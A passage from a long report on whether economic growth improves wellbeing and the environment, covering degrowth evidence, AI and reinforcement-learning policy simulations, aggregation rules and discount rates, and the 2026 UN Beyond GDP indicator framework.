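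Income and life expectancy rise together partly because healthy people work and learn more, which raises incomes. Capable governments may also produce both good clinics and strong economies. A country that doubled its income would therefore not necessarily move along the curve to the life expectancy of a country twice as rich. The curve also shifts over time. Life expectancy at a given national income was higher by the 1960s than in the 1930s, because countries had vaccines, antibiotics and insecticides against malaria.

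Preston estimated how far life expectancy would have risen if the curve relating it to income had stayed fixed and countries had only moved along it as their incomes grew. This movement accounted for 10 to 25 per cent of the actual rise between the 1930s and the 1960s, and the rest came from shifts in the curve itself. This weakens the claim that growth was the main cause of longer lives but does not refute it, because rich countries paid for much of the research that benefited poorer ones.

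Life satisfaction, which surveys often measure on a scale from 0 to 10, also rises with national income. It rises by roughly the same amount each time income doubles, without levelling off. If satisfaction is half a point higher with each doubling, an extra £2,000 a year goes with a gain of 0.5 points in a country where people earn £2,000, but only about 0.05 points where they earn £30,000.

Whether growth makes people in a given country more satisfied is harder to settle. The economist Richard Easterlin noticed in 1974 that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, yet Americans as a whole had not become happier as the country grew richer. American income per person more than doubled between the early 1970s and the late 2010s, but the share of Americans who called themselves very happy did not rise. One explanation is that people compare themselves with their neighbours, so they feel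 no better off when everyone's income rises. Another is that the best-off received much of the increase.

Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged Easterlin in 2008. They found that satisfaction had risen with growth in much of Europe, and also in Japan once they allowed for changes in the survey questions. They agreed that the United States was an exception. The survey scale makes the question harder to settle, because GDP has no upper limit but satisfaction scores stop at 10, and people who get used to a better life may raise their idea of what a 10 would be.

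There is good evidence that further growth in rich countries raises satisfaction only slightly at best, and weak evidence that it doesn't raise it at all. Small gains may still matter to someone who, like Cowen, expects them to compound for a century.

### Recessions and death rates

In rich countries, death rates have mostly fallen during recessions, which suggests that income does not protect health in the short run. The economist Christopher Ruhm compared American states from 1972 to 1991 and found that when a state's unemployment rate rose by one percentage point, its death rate fell by about half a per cent. Suicides rose, but deaths on the roads and from heart disease fell. Amy Finkelstein and colleagues reached a similar figure for the recession that began in 2007 by comparing areas it hit hard with areas it hardly affected. They found that cleaner air explained a substantial part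 of the fall in deaths.

The people who lose their jobs fare much worse. Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter followed long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in mass lay-offs. Their death rates were 50 to 100 per cent higher than otherwise expected in the year after, and still somewhat higher 20 years later. Both findings can be true, because a recession puts only a minority out of work, while everyone breathes the cleaner air.

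Supporters of degrowth can use this evidence to argue that falling output need not shorten lives, and that protecting people's jobs would remove much of the harm. But a recession lasts a year or two, and hospitals still have the equipment and trained staff that earlier growth paid for, so the studies cannot show what would happen to health after 20 years of lower income. If the benefit comes from cleaner air, a government could also get it by regulating exhaust fumes, without anyone losing a job.

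### The evidence on planned reductions in output

Researchers on degrowth have no national example to study, so they rely mainly on models and on trials of single policies. Giorgos Kallis and colleagues reviewed this research in The Lancet Planetary Health in 2025. They describe progress in modelling economies that manage without growth, in understanding why pensions, jobs and public services depend on growth, and in studying how countries could meet needs with fewer resources. They also name gaps, including how a government would win support for degrowth and how the change would affect poorer countries. The reviewers include Hickel, Raworth and O'Neill, so they were partly assessing a field they had helped to build.

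In 2020, Simone D'Alessandro and colleagues simulated three sets of policies for France up to 2050. Green growth cut emissions substantially but raised unemployment and inequality. Adding social policies, such as a job guarantee and shorter working hours, corrected this but led to a larger public deficit. Degrowth, which also reduced consumption and exports, cut emissions and inequality the most but led to the largest deficit, even with a wealth tax. Supporters of degrowth can cite the lower emissions and inequality, while critics can cite the deficit, which a government would have to finance.

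Critics often say that an economy with interest-bearing debt would collapse without growth. *Implications of zero-growth economics analysed with an agent-based model* (2025) cites several models in which an economy settles at a stable level without growth, and one by Barrett in which zero growth was generally no less stable than growth. Such models can refute the claim that collapse is inevitable, but they cannot show how real investors would behave if a government announced a permanent end to growth.

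Vogel and Hickel cite a scenario in which 30 European countries cut their energy use by 55 per cent by 2050, about half of it through lower consumption, and together stay within their fair share of the 1.5°C carbon budget. Similar national plans for Britain, France and Germany come close but fall short once imports are included. Vogel and Hickel also accept that Belgium and the United States have used up so much of their shares since 2020 that even ambitious reductions in demand might not be enough.

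Ivan Savin and Jeroen van den Bergh took a much harsher view of the research. In 2024 they reviewed 561 studies of degrowth and classed almost 90 per cent as opinion rather than analysis. Few studies used data, and fewer still used formal models. Those with data tended to rely on small samples or unusual cases, such as a single cooperative or eco-village, which could not support conclusions about a national economy. Most studies gave policy advice without evaluating the policies. Of the few that examined public support, most concluded that degrowth was politically infeasible.

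Van den Bergh advocates agrowth, so he also has a stake in the review's conclusion. The proportion of opinion pieces is a poor guide to the quality of the remaining tenth, and a young field that proposes a new kind of economy will naturally contain a lot of argument. Still, the review identifies a real imbalance, since supporters of degrowth have much better evidence that green growth has been too slow than that their own policies would be faster and leave people as healthy.

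### Growth in poorer countries

Supporters of degrowth also accept growth in the poorest countries, which contribute about 4 per cent of global overshoot on the median indicator. Even if these countries doubled their contribution, the total would rise by only about 4 per cent. They also have more to lose from a slump. Sarah Baird and colleagues studied 1.7 million births in 59 developing countries and found that a 1 per cent fall in GDP per person raised infant deaths by between 0.24 and 0.40 per 1,000 births. A 5 per cent fall would therefore mean one or two more deaths per 1,000. The contrast with American recessions is a good reason not to apply findings from rich countries to poor ones.

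Economic growth does not guarantee wellbeing. Output per person in China at least quadrupled between 1990 and 2010, but Easterlin and colleagues found that life satisfaction fell for about the first decade before recovering. They linked the fall to rising unemployment and the loss of the secure jobs and benefits that state firms had provided.

Poorer countries can grow more easily within a fair share of the carbon budget, because their low emissions per person leave more of that share unused. Vogel and Hickel think these countries could raise production enough to provide decent living standards and stay within their budgets if they had access to finance and clean technology. Das (2026), in *India rises five places to 45th in green transition ranking*, reports that clean electricity helped India's greenhouse gas emissions fall by 0.2 per cent in 2025 while its economy grew by about 7.6 per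 cent. This is encouraging, but one year doesn't establish a trend, and India's demand for coal is still rising.

Middle-income countries have 43 per cent of the world's people and cause about half of the overshoot, yet 29 per cent of their people fall below the typical social minimum. A rule to pursue growth in poor countries and sufficiency in rich ones would not settle what an AI should do in most of Latin America and much of Asia.

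### What could change people's minds

Critics of growth ought to reconsider if several large, rich economies cut their consumption-based emissions by 8 or 10 per cent a year for a decade while growing. It would then be hard to maintain that green growth is too slow for any reasonable target. If material footprints also fell and wildlife recovered in the same countries, that would rebut the claim that carbon is a special case.

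Supporters of green growth should become less confident if emissions stop falling once countries have replaced their coal plants and petrol cars, or if world emissions keep rising despite cheap solar power. If a country deliberately reduced its output, cut emissions faster than its growing neighbours and kept its hospitals funded, that would be stronger evidence for degrowth than any model. If a country tried this and its services deteriorated, or its voters reversed the policy within a few years, supporters of degrowth would have to explain why another attempt would go better.

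Other disagreements would remain even with perfect data. Vogel and Hickel's conclusion depends on dividing the carbon budget equally among people from 2020 onwards. Rich countries would get less if earlier emissions counted, and more if the budget were divided according to current emissions. No measurement can show which division is fair, whether a 50 per cent chance of staying below a limit is good enough, how many extra years of comfort would justify the loss of a species, or whether a small rise in satisfaction for rich people is worth having.

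Changing only the temperature limit can change whether a country's growth counts as green, as Britain's results for 1.5°C and 1.7°C show. An AI could calculate the emissions cuts needed for either limit, but someone would have to tell it which one to use.

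## What simulated economies show when the AI's objective is changed

In a simulated economy, researchers can test how changing an AI's objective, such as its temperature limit, alters its policies. They keep the equations and policy tools the same, change the objective, and compare the results. Governments can't do this with a real country, because they can't rerun the same years with a different objective.

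### Health against output in a simulated pandemic

The AI Economist, a project at the software company Salesforce, first used reinforcement learning to design income taxes. Its researchers then applied the method to the Covid-19 pandemic. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021) simulated the United States from March 2020, with one learning agent representing the federal government and 51 others representing the governments of the states and Washington, D.C.

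| | State agents | Federal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Policy tool | Strictness of restrictions, on a ten-point scale | Direct payments of $0 to $55 per person per day |
| How often it could change | At most every 28 days | Every 90 days |
| Health index | Falls with deaths in the state | Falls with deaths nationwide |
| Economic index | Rises with the state's output, including federal payments | Rises with national output, minus the cost of borrowing for the payments |

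Stricter restrictions slowed infections but raised unemployment. Each agent tried to maximise a weighted sum of its two indices:

*F* = *αH* + (1 − *α*)*E*

*H* is the health index, *E* is the economic index and *α* is the weight on health. Trott and colleagues scaled the indices so that keeping everything open gave *H* = 0 and *E* = 1, while the strictest restrictions gave *H* = 1 and *E* = 0.

The two levels interacted because each further loss of output lowered a state's economic index more than the last. Before scaling, the index was 2 − 1/*x*, where *x* is output as a share of its normal level. A fall in output from 100 to 90 per cent of normal lowered the index by 0.11 points, and a fall from 90 to 80 per cent lowered it by 0.14. Federal payments raised a state's measured output, so a state that received them lost less by closing more businesses. The federal agent could therefore use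 payments to encourage stricter restrictions, but it had to learn how the states would respond while they were learning to respond to it.

Trott and colleagues didn't know how much real governments valued health, so they estimated the weight on health that would make each government's actual 2020 policies look best. With those weights, the AI agents imposed stricter restrictions than real governments at the start and eased them sooner. The simulation had fewer deaths but higher average unemployment. Federal payments came to about $35 billion, compared with $630 billion in reality.

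The researchers then retrained the agents with other weights. In one version they quadrupled the ratio of the federal agent's health weight to its economic weight, which would raise a health weight of 0.5 to 0.8. The federal agent's payments rose to an average of $4.4 trillion, about a fifth of annual US GDP, and the states tightened their restrictions. The virus and the available policies were the same, so the change in weights caused spending to rise more than a hundredfold.

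The effect also depended on whose weights changed. When the states valued health more, their health index rose and their economic index fell. When the federal agent valued health more, the states' health index rose and their economic index tended to rise too, because the federal payments counted as state output. The cost appeared only in the federal accounts, as borrowing, so a governor who looked only at the state's figures might have concluded that health and the economy no longer conflicted.

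With the estimated weights, the AI's policies scored 4.7 per cent higher for the federal government than the real policies did in the same simulation, and higher for 33 of the 51 states. The comparison is unfair to the people in charge at the time, because Trott and colleagues fitted the simulation to data from throughout 2020, so the agents trained on information that nobody had in March. The simulation also left out infections that crossed state lines. In a comparison with data from the first four months of 2021, it accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in unemployment but only 35 per cent of the variation in deaths. The researchers called the work a proof of concept and did not endorse using its policies.

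### A language model that tests its taxes first

Researchers using reinforcement learning have to retrain agents for each new objective. In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) instead gave the objective to a language model, a version of the Chinese system DeepSeek. The language model proposes several policies, tests each in a simulated American economy, and picks one based on the results. The simulated households imitate the spending and working hours of real households in a US survey, and equations connect them to firms, a bank and a government.

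For comparison, the same language model chose policies for the same objective without using the simulation. The table shows how the 2025 results of planning with the simulation differed from those of this direct advice in runs without an epidemic.

| Objective | What the language model chose after simulation | Change in the objective | Change in hours worked | Change in GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
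| GDP, through taxes | Lower and less progressive income taxes | +8.89% | +13.29% | +8.89% |
| Welfare, through taxes | Higher and more progressive income taxes | +34.40% | −12.39% | −11.11% |
| GDP, through pensions | Later retirement and generally lower contributions | +2.05% | +3.10% | +2.05% |
| Pension fund, through pensions | Contributions of 17.5% instead of 9.4% | +87.11% | −3.41% | −2.47% |

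Mi and colleagues state the baseline only for the GDP results, but the design of the experiment implies that the welfare and pension-fund results are also each compared with direct advice on the same objective. The gain of 8.89 per cent and the loss of 11.11 per cent are therefore measured against different baselines, and they do not show that aiming at GDP makes the economy 20 per cent larger than aiming at welfare. Suppose that direct advice on GDP leads to an economy of size 100. If direct advice on welfare also leads to 100, planning with the simulation gives 108.9 when the objective is GDP and 88.9 when it is welfare. If direct advice on welfare leads to 90, the welfare figure falls to 80.

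The tax changes are also measured against two different sets of direct advice. The experiment does show that access to the simulation moved the language model's taxes in opposite directions, depending on its objective. Mi and colleagues tested only one language model, and a stronger one might give better direct advice and so gain less from the simulation.

The growth under the GDP objective came from people working more. Hours rose by 13.29 per cent, equivalent to adding more than five hours to a 40-hour week. Because hours rose faster than GDP, output per hour was about 4 per cent lower than under direct advice. Cowen's Wealth Plus would deduct the lost leisure, but the GDP objective given to the language model did not include leisure.

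### What the welfare score counts

Mi and colleagues built their economy with a simulator called EconGym. In *EconGym* (2025), a government that aims at welfare maximises the sum of every household's score:

*W* = Σ [*c*^(1 − *σ*) / (1 − *σ*) − *h*^(1 + *γ*) / (1 + *γ*)]

Here *c* is a household's consumption and *h* is the amount it works. The first term increases with consumption, and *σ* sets how quickly extra consumption loses value. The second term subtracts the burden of work, and *γ* sets how quickly that burden grows.

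If *σ* is 2, an extra £10,000 of spending raises the score of a household that spends £10,000 by 15 times as much as that of a household that spends £50,000. Moving money from rich to poor therefore raises total welfare. Working less also raises it if consumption stays the same. Both effects give the language model a reason to choose higher and more progressive taxes, even though they reduce GDP.

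The rise of 34.40 per cent does not mean that people were a third better off, because adding the same constant to every household's score would change the percentage without changing which policy was best. If total welfare rose from 100 to 134.4, for example, adding 100 to both totals would make the same improvement a rise of 17.2 per cent.

The formula includes neither health nor nature. The government in EconGym receives data on public debt, wages, prices, inflation, GDP and the distribution of income, but not on emissions or forests. Mi and colleagues use "sustainability" to mean the growth of a pension fund, though EconGym's equations define the reward for pension sustainability as GDP growth. A minister who asked such a system for a sustainable policy could receive a plan to fill the pension fund, with no estimate of its effect on the climate.

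### Learning agents in climate-economy models

In *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies* (2019), Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues trained agents on a small model of the world that does include the environment. It tracks three quantities: excess carbon in the air, economic output, and knowledge of renewable energy, which accumulates as people use that energy. The agent could support clean energy with carbon taxes and subsidies, lower the economy's basic growth rate, do both, or do neither. It failed if excess carbon passed 345 billion tonnes or if output fell below $40 trillion a year, a minimum meant to protect living standards.

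In this model, the growth rate of output is the basic rate minus climate damage:

growth = *β* − *θA*

The basic growth rate *β* is 3 per cent a year, *A* is excess carbon and *θ* is the damage from each tonne. The model starts with 240 billion tonnes of excess carbon, which cuts growth by about 2.1 percentage points to 0.9 per cent. Later work with the same model includes a "degrowth" option that halves the basic rate to 1.5 per cent, so output would at first shrink by about 0.6 per cent a year.

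Strnad and colleagues gave agents one of two rewards. The survival reward was one point for each step the world stayed within the limits and zero otherwise. The distance reward was larger the further the world stayed from the limits.

After enough training, agents with the distance reward always found a green future, in which excess carbon falls towards zero. Some agents with the survival reward found the same future, but others settled into one that ran on fossil fuels and stayed close to the limits. Those agents had to manage the economy constantly and could no longer reach the green future.

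The survival reward is a simple version of satisficing. It gave a safe future and a precarious one the same points, so the agent had no incentive to choose the safe one. Requiring a safety margin could prevent this.

Agents generally had to begin with both policies to reach the green future, and later rely mainly on support for clean energy. Supporters of degrowth could cite this as evidence that slowing the economy helps for a time, although output in the green future then grows forever. The equations allow endless growth because renewable energy causes no damage and the model contains no minerals or wildlife. The possibility of green growth is therefore built into the model, so the simulations cannot be used to test it.

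Strnad and colleagues also tried a model with seven quantities, including population, temperature and carbon stored on land. Successful agents protected nature throughout and subsidised renewables most of the time, but delayed the carbon tax. An immediate tax would have pushed consumption below the social minimum of $7,850 per person. Earlier in training, agents often did nothing between years 20 and 60. This kept the world within its limits at the time but led it to exceed the carbon limit after year 100. The agents needed many more practice runs to learn to act before the danger was visible.

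### When different objectives lead to the same policy

Wolf, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?*, returned to the three-quantity model and compared three rewards.

| Reward | How the agent earned it |
|---|---|
| Distance | More points for staying further from the limits |
| Policy cost | The same points, halved in a year with one policy and quartered in a year with both |
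| Goal | One point for reaching the green future, and minus one for crossing a limit |

Changing the reward changed the agents' later decisions. As expected, agents penalised for using policies left the economy alone more often than the others. But in the runs that Wolf and colleagues examined, agents made the same mix of choices over the first 50 yearly decisions under every reward. They used both policies about 75 per cent of the time and supported clean energy alone the other 25 per cent. The model has few routes to the green future, and all of them begin with strong action. In such a situation, people who disagree about the long-term aim might still agree on what to do for several decades.

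The policy-cost reward also gives a clean-energy policy the same penalty as halving growth, although voters might accept one much more readily than the other. *Climate Change Policy Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which used the same penalties, describes them as "arbitrarily chosen" for simplicity.

The policy depends on the AI's method as well as its objective, so an AI with a sensible objective can still pursue it badly. Wolf and colleagues found that agents with the same reward but different learning methods often behaved differently. In EconGym, language models that controlled taxes, pensions and interest rates together kept the economy going for only 7 simulated years, while a combination of standard economic rules kept it going for 84.

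Results also depend on what other countries want. In *Crafting desirable climate trajectories with RL explored socio-environmental simulations* (2024), cooperating agents consistently reduced emissions and improved the economy, but agents with opposing rewards rarely reached a desirable climate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) covers experiments with RICE-N, which divides the world into regions that trade and negotiate. Each region's agent seeks the benefits of consumption for its own people. With the same underlying economy, different negotiating rules led to materially different climate and economic outcomes. Changing the objective of one country's AI might therefore achieve less than a better climate treaty.

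*Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a set of policies that trade off global output against temperature, rather than fixing a single objective in advance. It highlights a climate policy, an economic policy and a compromise. The climate policy allows slightly more warming than the coolest option because this brought a substantial economic gain.

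Even with a fixed objective, which policy looks best can depend on how researchers read the results. *GCAM-Gym* (2026), a test of AI methods for finding climate policies, records the policy with the highest overall score separately from the cheapest one that meets a temperature target, and the two may differ.

### The Lucas critique

All these experiments rely on the assumption that the simulated economy would respond to a new policy roughly as a real one would. One reason to doubt such assumptions is the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. People base their decisions partly on the policies they expect, so a pattern in past data may disappear when the government changes its policy.

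Suppose that income tax has stayed near 30 per cent for years and that, in the data from those years, people worked 0.2 per cent less for each percentage point added to the rate. A government then lets an AI use that figure to reset the tax every year. Because the rate now changes annually, workers learn to delay bonuses and overtime until a year with a low rate, and the figure no longer predicts what they do.

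The AI Economist deals with part of this problem. Its state agents learn new behaviour when federal payments change, but the people in each state follow fixed equations. A given level of restrictions therefore always has the same effect on infections, whereas real people might stop complying after a long lockdown. To test whether errors in the equations would matter, Trott and colleagues varied the effect of restrictions on infections by up to 15 per cent and on unemployment by up to 50 per cent. The AI's policies still beat the real ones in most cases. The test covers wrong numbers in the equations, but not changes in people's behaviour that the equations leave out.

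Mi and colleagues trained their simulated households to imitate both how much real households spent and worked and how those amounts changed. This prepares the simulation for a new policy better than imitating the amounts alone. But the training records come from 2014 to 2018, so they provide little evidence of how people would respond to taxes unlike any in those years.

Changes in working hours are also among the things the simulation predicts least accurately, with an error of 0.94 on a scale where predicting the average change for every household would score 1. Yet the 8.89 per cent gain in GDP depends on people working much more when taxes fall. This doubt remains even though Mi and colleagues' one-year forecasts of output, consumption and capital for 2024 were within 0.8 per cent of the real figures, because those forecasts did not test the tax policies that the language model proposed.

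The choice of model can even change the direction of an effect. Mi and colleagues compared their simulation with an established model by the economist Mark Gertler, applying the same path of higher government borrowing to both. In the short run, output rose by 0.1 per cent in their simulation and fell by 0.5 per cent in Gertler's. Nobody has observed the real American economy on that path, so the comparison cannot establish which model is right. An AI with a GDP objective could recommend the borrowing using one model and reject it using the other.

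A finance ministry could reduce this risk by running the same objective through several models and treating advice that differed between them as unreliable. It could also test how well each model predicts the effects of past tax changes that its designers had not used to build it. A model that failed this test would be a poor basis for advice, whatever the AI's objective.

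## How several national aims are combined into one objective

Even if an AI's forecasts were perfect, the rule for combining a country's aims could decide which policy wins.

Suppose an AI scores two policies from 0 to 10 on income, health and the environment. Policy A brings high incomes and a badly damaged environment, and scores 9, 5 and 1. Policy B scores 5, 5 and 4.

| Rule | Policy A | Policy B | Winner |
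|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average, equal weights | 5.0 | 4.67 | A |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 3.56 | 4.64 | B |
| Ordinary average, half the weight on the environment | 4.0 | 4.5 | B |
| Every score must reach 4 | Fails | Passes | B |

The geometric mean multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root. In the third rule, income and health each have a quarter of the weight. Under any ordinary weighted average, policy A wins if the weight on income is more than three-quarters of the weight on the environment. The weight on health makes no difference because both policies score 5 on health.

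### What an averaging rule assumes

With equal weights, the ordinary average lets one extra point of income make up for one lost point of environment, however little environment is left. The geometric mean responds to proportions. Under policy A, raising the environment score from 1 to 2 would help as much as doubling the income score from 9 to 18, which the scale does not even allow. Both rules belong to one family:

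*M* = [(*x*₁^*p* + *x*₂^*p* + *x*₃^*p*) / 3]^(1/*p*)

The three *x* values are the scores, and *p* controls how much a strong score can make up for a weak one. Setting *p* to 1 gives the ordinary average, and letting it approach 0 gives the geometric mean. As *p* falls further below 0, the result approaches the lowest of the three scores. Policy A ranks higher than policy B if *p* is above about 0.74, and lower if *p* is below that.

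*Moving beyond GDP is no longer a rhetorical ambition* (Club of Rome, 2026) argues against simple weighted averages, because gains in health or education often bring diminishing returns and a serious weakness in one area can limit what the others achieve. It favors rules under which good results only partly compensate for bad ones.

A geometric mean gives the most weight to gains in whichever aim has the lowest score, and that may be income. The UN's Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income, switched from an ordinary average to a geometric mean in 2010. The economist Martin Ravallion pointed out that this greatly reduced the weight on long life in poor countries. If a country scores 2 on income and 6 on health, a small gain in income counts three times as much as an equal gain in health. Ravallion warned that a poor country whose health service collapsed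 could still improve its index with a little economic growth.

The choice of scale also affects the result. Suppose the environment score measures carbon dioxide emissions per person, with 10 for no emissions and 0 for 20 tonnes. Policy A's 18 tonnes then score 1 and policy B's 12 tonnes score 4. If statisticians put the zero at 40 tonnes instead, the same emissions score 5.5 and 7. Policy A now scores higher on all three averages, and both policies pass the threshold of 4, even though the weights are unchanged. Changing the scale would not affect a limit set in tonnes.

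### Whether produced wealth can replace lost nature

The choice between averages and thresholds resembles an old dispute in environmental economics between weak and strong sustainability. An ordinary average fits weak sustainability, under which a society need only keep the total value of its capital from falling, so it may sell forests to pay for universities. An environmental threshold fits strong sustainability, which holds that some natural systems have no substitute and that people must keep them intact whatever else they gain.

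Robert Solow, who won a Nobel prize for his work on growth, argued that people owe their descendants the capacity to be as well off as they are, rather than any particular copper mine or oil field. He made an exception for unique places such as Yosemite. John Hartwick showed in 1977 that a country could keep its consumption steady forever by investing all its profits from an exhaustible resource in machines and buildings. His result assumes that machines can keep replacing the resource as it runs out.

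The ecological economist Herman Daly doubted this because produced capital usually needs nature to work with. For example, a bigger fishing fleet catches nothing if there are no fish left.

The Pacific island of Nauru is a well-known test case for weak sustainability. Phosphate mining stripped about four-fifths of the island, and the government put some of the profits into a trust fund to replace the income. Bad investments then destroyed most of the fund. A defender of weak sustainability can say that Nauru broke the rule by failing to preserve its total wealth. But even a well-run fund would have left the islanders with a stony interior where little grows, and money may not make up for that loss.

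Some resources are easier to replace than others. Fibre-optic cable has replaced much copper wire, but there is no substitute for the ozone layer. Minimum scores can be too rigid, though. If every score must reach 4, an AI would reject a policy that scored 9, 9 and 3.9 on three aims and accept one that scored 4, 4 and 4. A government could set strict limits only for systems that people cannot replace or repair, and allow trade-offs elsewhere.

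### Discounting and the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus

Many environmental harms arrive decades after the policy that caused them, so an objective also has to combine present benefits with future damage. Economists usually do this with a discount rate, the yearly rate at which future benefits and harms count for less than present ones. A formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey breaks the rate into parts:

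*r* = *δ* + *ηg*

Here *δ* is pure time preference, the rate at which wellbeing counts for less only because it comes later; *g* is growth in consumption per person; and *η* is aversion to inequality, which sets how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer.

Nicholas Stern used a low discount rate in his 2006 review of climate economics for the British government. William Nordhaus, who created the DICE model, criticised the review in 2007 and used a much higher rate.

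| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (*δ*) | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Aversion to inequality (*η*) | 1 | 2 |
| Growth (*g*) | 1.3% | About 2% |
| Discount rate (*r*) | 1.4% | About 5.5% |
| What $1 million of damage in 100 years counts for today | About $249,000 | About $4,700 |

An AI with Stern's values would therefore spend about 53 times as much to prevent the same damage. When Nordhaus put Stern's values into the DICE model, the recommended carbon tax for 2015 rose about tenfold.

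Stern argued that a person's date of birth should not affect how much their wellbeing counts. He discounted future wellbeing only for the chance that nobody will be alive to benefit. His rate of 0.1 per cent a year implies roughly a 10 per cent chance of human extinction within a century. At Nordhaus's rate of 1.5 per cent, suffering counts for half as much if it happens 47 years later. Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to discount wellbeing merely because it comes later.

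Nordhaus wanted the discount rate to match the returns people actually earn and accept. At 5.5 per cent, $100,000 grows to about $21 million in a century. If a government spends that $100,000 on preventing $1 million of damage a century from now, it leaves future generations much poorer than if it had invested the money for them. He also objected to economists imposing their own ethics on everyone else. The investment argument works only if successive governments leave the fund alone for 100 years, and if money can make up for what the damage destroys. Market returns also reflect the choices of people alive now, in which future people have no part.

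Another objection is that impartiality between generations could require too much sacrifice. Partha Dasgupta calculated that in a simple economy with a 4 per cent return on capital and no technical progress, Stern's values would require people to save 97.5 per cent of their income. Hardly anyone thinks this is a duty. Kenneth Arrow concluded that people may reasonably give some priority to their own generation. A defender of Stern can reply that technical progress and a higher aversion to inequality would each lower the required saving.

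But raising that aversion also raises the discount rate. If consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, people in a century will be about seven times as rich, and a strong egalitarian will not want poorer people today to make large sacrifices for them. About two-thirds of the gap between Stern's and Nordhaus's discount rates comes from this part of the formula, *ηg*, and the rest from pure time preference. When Nordhaus kept Stern's *δ* but raised *η* to 3, the carbon tax fell back to roughly its original level.

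The discount rate therefore depends on whether the economy keeps growing. If growth stopped, *ηg* would be zero, and $1 million of damage in 100 years would be valued today at about $905,000 with Stern's time preference and $226,000 with Nordhaus's. A supporter of degrowth and a supporter of growth could agree on every ethical question and still value the same future flood very differently.

In 2008, Thomas Sterner and Martin Persson argued that if manufactured goods become plentiful while nature becomes scarce, each remaining piece of nature should become more valuable. They found that allowing for this could justify deep, early cuts in emissions even with a high discount rate. A planner who assumes that goods can easily replace nature would miss this effect.

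The two famous rates are now near the edges of the range that experts recommend. Moritz Drupp and colleagues surveyed about 200 experts on discounting and reported in 2018 that the median recommended rate was 2 per cent, and that more than three-quarters found that rate acceptable. At 2 per cent, the $1 million counts for about $138,000. The survey shows what specialists think, but it doesn't give them special authority to decide how much people owe to later generations.

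### The United Nations framework of 2026

Governments have started to discuss what should count alongside GDP, but not how much weight each thing should have. In the 2024 Pact for the Future, UN member states asked for a limited set of indicators to complement GDP. Secretary-General António Guterres appointed the 14 members of the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP in May 2025. Its chairs were the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig, and its members included Joseph Stiglitz, who had helped lead an earlier international commission on the same subject. The group presented 31 indicators a year later.

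| Part of the framework | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles: peace, human rights and respect for the planet | 5 | Deaths in conflict, greenhouse gas emissions, how intact biodiversity is |
| Current wellbeing | 14 | Household income, healthy life expectancy, loneliness, air pollution |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Wealth share of the richest 1 per cent, poverty, women's pay relative to men's |
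| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Produced capital, trust in other people, environmental assets |

Nearly half of the indicators come from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, so many countries already collect the data. The framework measures outcomes and leaves out what helps produce them, such as research and technology. Nature counts as valuable both in itself and for its benefits to people. The framework has no discount rate and represents the future through the stocks of capital people will inherit. Anyone who combined the indicators would still have to choose how much weight to give those stocks relative to wellbeing today.

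The expert group chose a dashboard, a set of indicators reported side by side, because it shows where a country is doing well and where it needs to act. The experts admit that its main weakness is that it cannot show whether a country is better off overall when one indicator improves and another gets worse. GDP appeals to journalists and ministers partly because it is always a single figure. The experts therefore recommended developing a few headline numbers as well, but they could not agree on any.

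The simpler of two possible objectives is household income adjusted for inequality. The adjustment could use the Gini index, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 if one person has everything. Suppose average income is £30,000, the country's index is 0.40 and the international reference level is 0.36. One way to make the adjustment is to multiply income by (1 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.36), which gives about £28,100. The broader objective would also penalise poor results in areas such as health or the environment. A 10 per cent penalty for short lives would reduce the figure to about £25,300. But the country could cancel that penalty by raising its income by 11 per cent, so higher income could still make up for early deaths or lost nature.

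The expert group also compared ways of setting weights. Statistical methods can derive them from patterns in the data, but this hides the value judgement. One common method gives the most weight to indicators that rise and fall together, so it could give biodiversity almost no weight if it did not follow income and health. Equal weights are easy to explain but arbitrary. Experts or the public can discuss the weights, though the result depends on who takes part and how the organisers put the question. Researchers can also estimate what people would give up for something they value. If a sick person on £30,000 would accept £22,000 in exchange for good health, economists can treat £22,000 as that person's "equivalent income". Giovannini, Benczur and colleagues describe European work that uses equivalent income to combine lifespans and inequality with income. People's preferences are a weaker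 guide to the value of things they have never noticed, such as some insects.

Fleurbaey (2026), in *On dashboards and indicators*, argues that a summary indicator and a dashboard belong together, and that the summary should determine what goes into the dashboard. People would then have to say what they mean by progress before choosing the statistics. Samans, Ben Rouin and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing Beyond GDP*, propose a headline measure that combines GDP with an index of living standards. The Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative prefers to count how many shortfalls each person suffers at once, which population averages can miss. If a tenth of people lack clean water and a tenth lack schooling, separate averages cannot show whether these are the same people.

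### How states responded

Most governments welcomed the report in May, but several objected to particular indicators or to how others might use them. According to the United Nations transcript of the first meeting, Pakistan asked how the indicators would be weighed if they affected access to development finance. It also argued that countries that had contributed least to global emissions should not face assessments that held back their development. Russia opposed subjective measures and any division of states into good and bad. China preferred objective indicators and rejected a single model for every country. Brazil asked whether an index built only from currently available data would be biased towards some parts of the framework.

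Countries disagree partly because money is at stake. Many developing countries hope that broader indicators will help them get cheap loans, because a country can have a fairly high income and still be vulnerable to hurricanes or debt. The Group of 77 (2026), which speaks for developing countries, asked what role the indicators could play in such lending and how they would support economic growth. Canada, Australia and New Zealand said in a joint response to the report that helping countries get such loans should not be the framework's main purpose, since other indices already do this. AOSIS (2026), the alliance of small island states, wanted governments to examine the report before endorsing it and to keep the framework voluntary.

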